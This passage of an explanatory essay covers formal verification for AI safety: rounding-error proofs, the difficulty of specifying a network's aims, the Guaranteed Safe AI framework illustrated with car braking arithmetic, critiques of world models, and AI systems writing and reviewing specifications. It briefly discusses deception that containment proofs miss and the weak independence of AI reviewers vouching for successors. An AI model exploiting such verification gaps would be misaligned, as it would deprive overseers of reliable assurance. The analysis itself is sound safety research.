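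Such specifications can be very precise for numerical code. A neural network mostly multiplies pairs of numbers and adds the results. When a program adds 1,000 such products in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a standard theorem limits the rounding error to about 0.006 per cent of the sum of their absolute values, as long as no result is too large or too small to represent. Someone can prove that a fast routine stays within this limit for every set of inputs within range, but the proof would still hold if the network gave dangerous medical advice.

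The aims of a network are different because nobody knows how to write them down as a property to be proved. A programmer chooses each part of an ordinary program for a purpose, but training produces billions of numbers without labelling what any of them is for. One could specify behaviour instead, by requiring every output to be acceptable, but then "acceptable" needs a definition. A command that deletes a folder is harmless if the folder holds unwanted copies and disastrous if it holds a hospital's only patient records. The command is the same in both cases, so a definition based only on the output cannot distinguish them.

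A correctness proof for a network's training program would show that the network is the result of the intended calculation on the chosen data, but not what the network will do in situations the data did not cover. People can prove narrower facts about a finished network, such as that small changes to an image do not change how the network classifies it. These facts are useful, but even together they do not prove that the network's aims are acceptable.

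*Containment Verification* (2026) works within this limit. It proves restrictions on an agent's actions but does not cover truthfulness or deception, because those depend on what the agent's output means.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs to cover more than access. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed building powerful AI systems so that they provably satisfy requirements that people have specified. AI systems would find the proofs, and people would not have to trust them, because a simple checker could confirm the result. David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, developed a broader framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three components:

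- A world model describes mathematically how the system's environment behaves and how the system affects it.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee, such as a limit on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Suppose, for example, that the specification requires a self-driving car never to hit a stationary obstacle that appears 40 metres ahead, and the world model assumes that the brakes act at once and always achieve a deceleration of at least 6 metres per second squared. A car that brakes steadily with deceleration a from speed v stops after v²/(2a). At 20 metres per second, the car therefore stops within 34 metres, and the verifier can prove that it is safe. On ice, however, the brakes may achieve only 2 metres per second squared. The car then needs 100 metres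 to stop, so it hits the obstacle even though the proof contains no error.

Critics think most of the difficulty lies in the world model and the specification. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs could at best cover rough approximations of what an AI system does in the physical world, over short periods. Even the car's specification leaves out the driver behind, who may not be able to stop in time. A rule that the car must not cause any injury would cover that driver, but then the world model would have to describe how other people drive.

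*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* answers part of this objection. A world model need not be complete, because the detail it requires depends on the specification and on where people use the system. Its designers can also make it overestimate what might go wrong. If the car's model allows for ice everywhere, the verifier can still prove the car safe at speeds up to √(2 × 2 × 40), or about 12.6 metres per second (45 kilometres per hour). The guarantee then covers icy roads, but the car can never drive faster than that on any road. Users would have to decide whether to accept that limit.

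These replies are convincing for a machine with a limited job, but much weaker for a general-purpose AI system that writes software and advises millions of people. The framework requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. If the specification forbids serious harm of any kind, almost anything people do with the advice could matter. Allowing for the worst case would then rule out nearly every answer.

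The problem remains when a model learns how the world works from data. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, draws on 163 works and concludes that accurate predictions are not enough to show that such a model is safe. For example, a model might predict braking correctly on dry roads but overestimate the grip on ice. If it is tested mostly in summer, its average error will be tiny. A planner that looks for the fastest route may then choose an icy shortcut because the model overestimates how well the car will brake there.

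### When AI systems write and review the specification

If AI systems also write and review specifications, people will have less to read. A proof can show that a long specification implies a shorter one. For example, someone who wants to know whether one program can tamper with another can read seL4's integrity theorem and the access policy instead of every operation in the abstract specification. An AI system could write hundreds of pages of detailed requirements and prove that they imply one page of properties that people care about. People would still need to understand that page and the definitions it relies on.

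People might not have to read formulas. Suppose two AI systems independently write specifications for sorting, and a solver searches for an input on which the two differ. It might find that for [3, 1, 3], one specification requires [1, 3] and the other [1, 3, 3]. A person can choose between these answers without knowing any logic. Examples can also reveal requirements that nobody thought to write down. An accountant will object at once to a cheque for $0.00, though few accountants would have thought to list a rule against such cheques.

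This method reveals a problem only when the two specifications disagree. If both leave out running time, the solver finds no difference and nobody is asked about it. AI systems often make the same mistakes, as their translations of mathematics show, so a second AI reviewer is less independent than it seems. De Millo and colleagues similarly said in 1979 that a proof has value only if people derive the program and the specification independently.

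People therefore need to read less of the formal text, but they still have to decide which properties matter, which parts of the world a model can leave out, and how much speed or convenience to give up for a guarantee. Little of this work remains in pure mathematics once someone has settled what the statement means. More remains for payroll software or an operating system, though examples and short theorems can make it manageable.

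People must still understand nearly as much about a trained network's aims as before, because there is no formal specification for a kernel to check a proof against. An AI reviewer's report that its successor's aims are acceptable may be useful evidence, but people who rely on it are trusting the reviewer's judgement.
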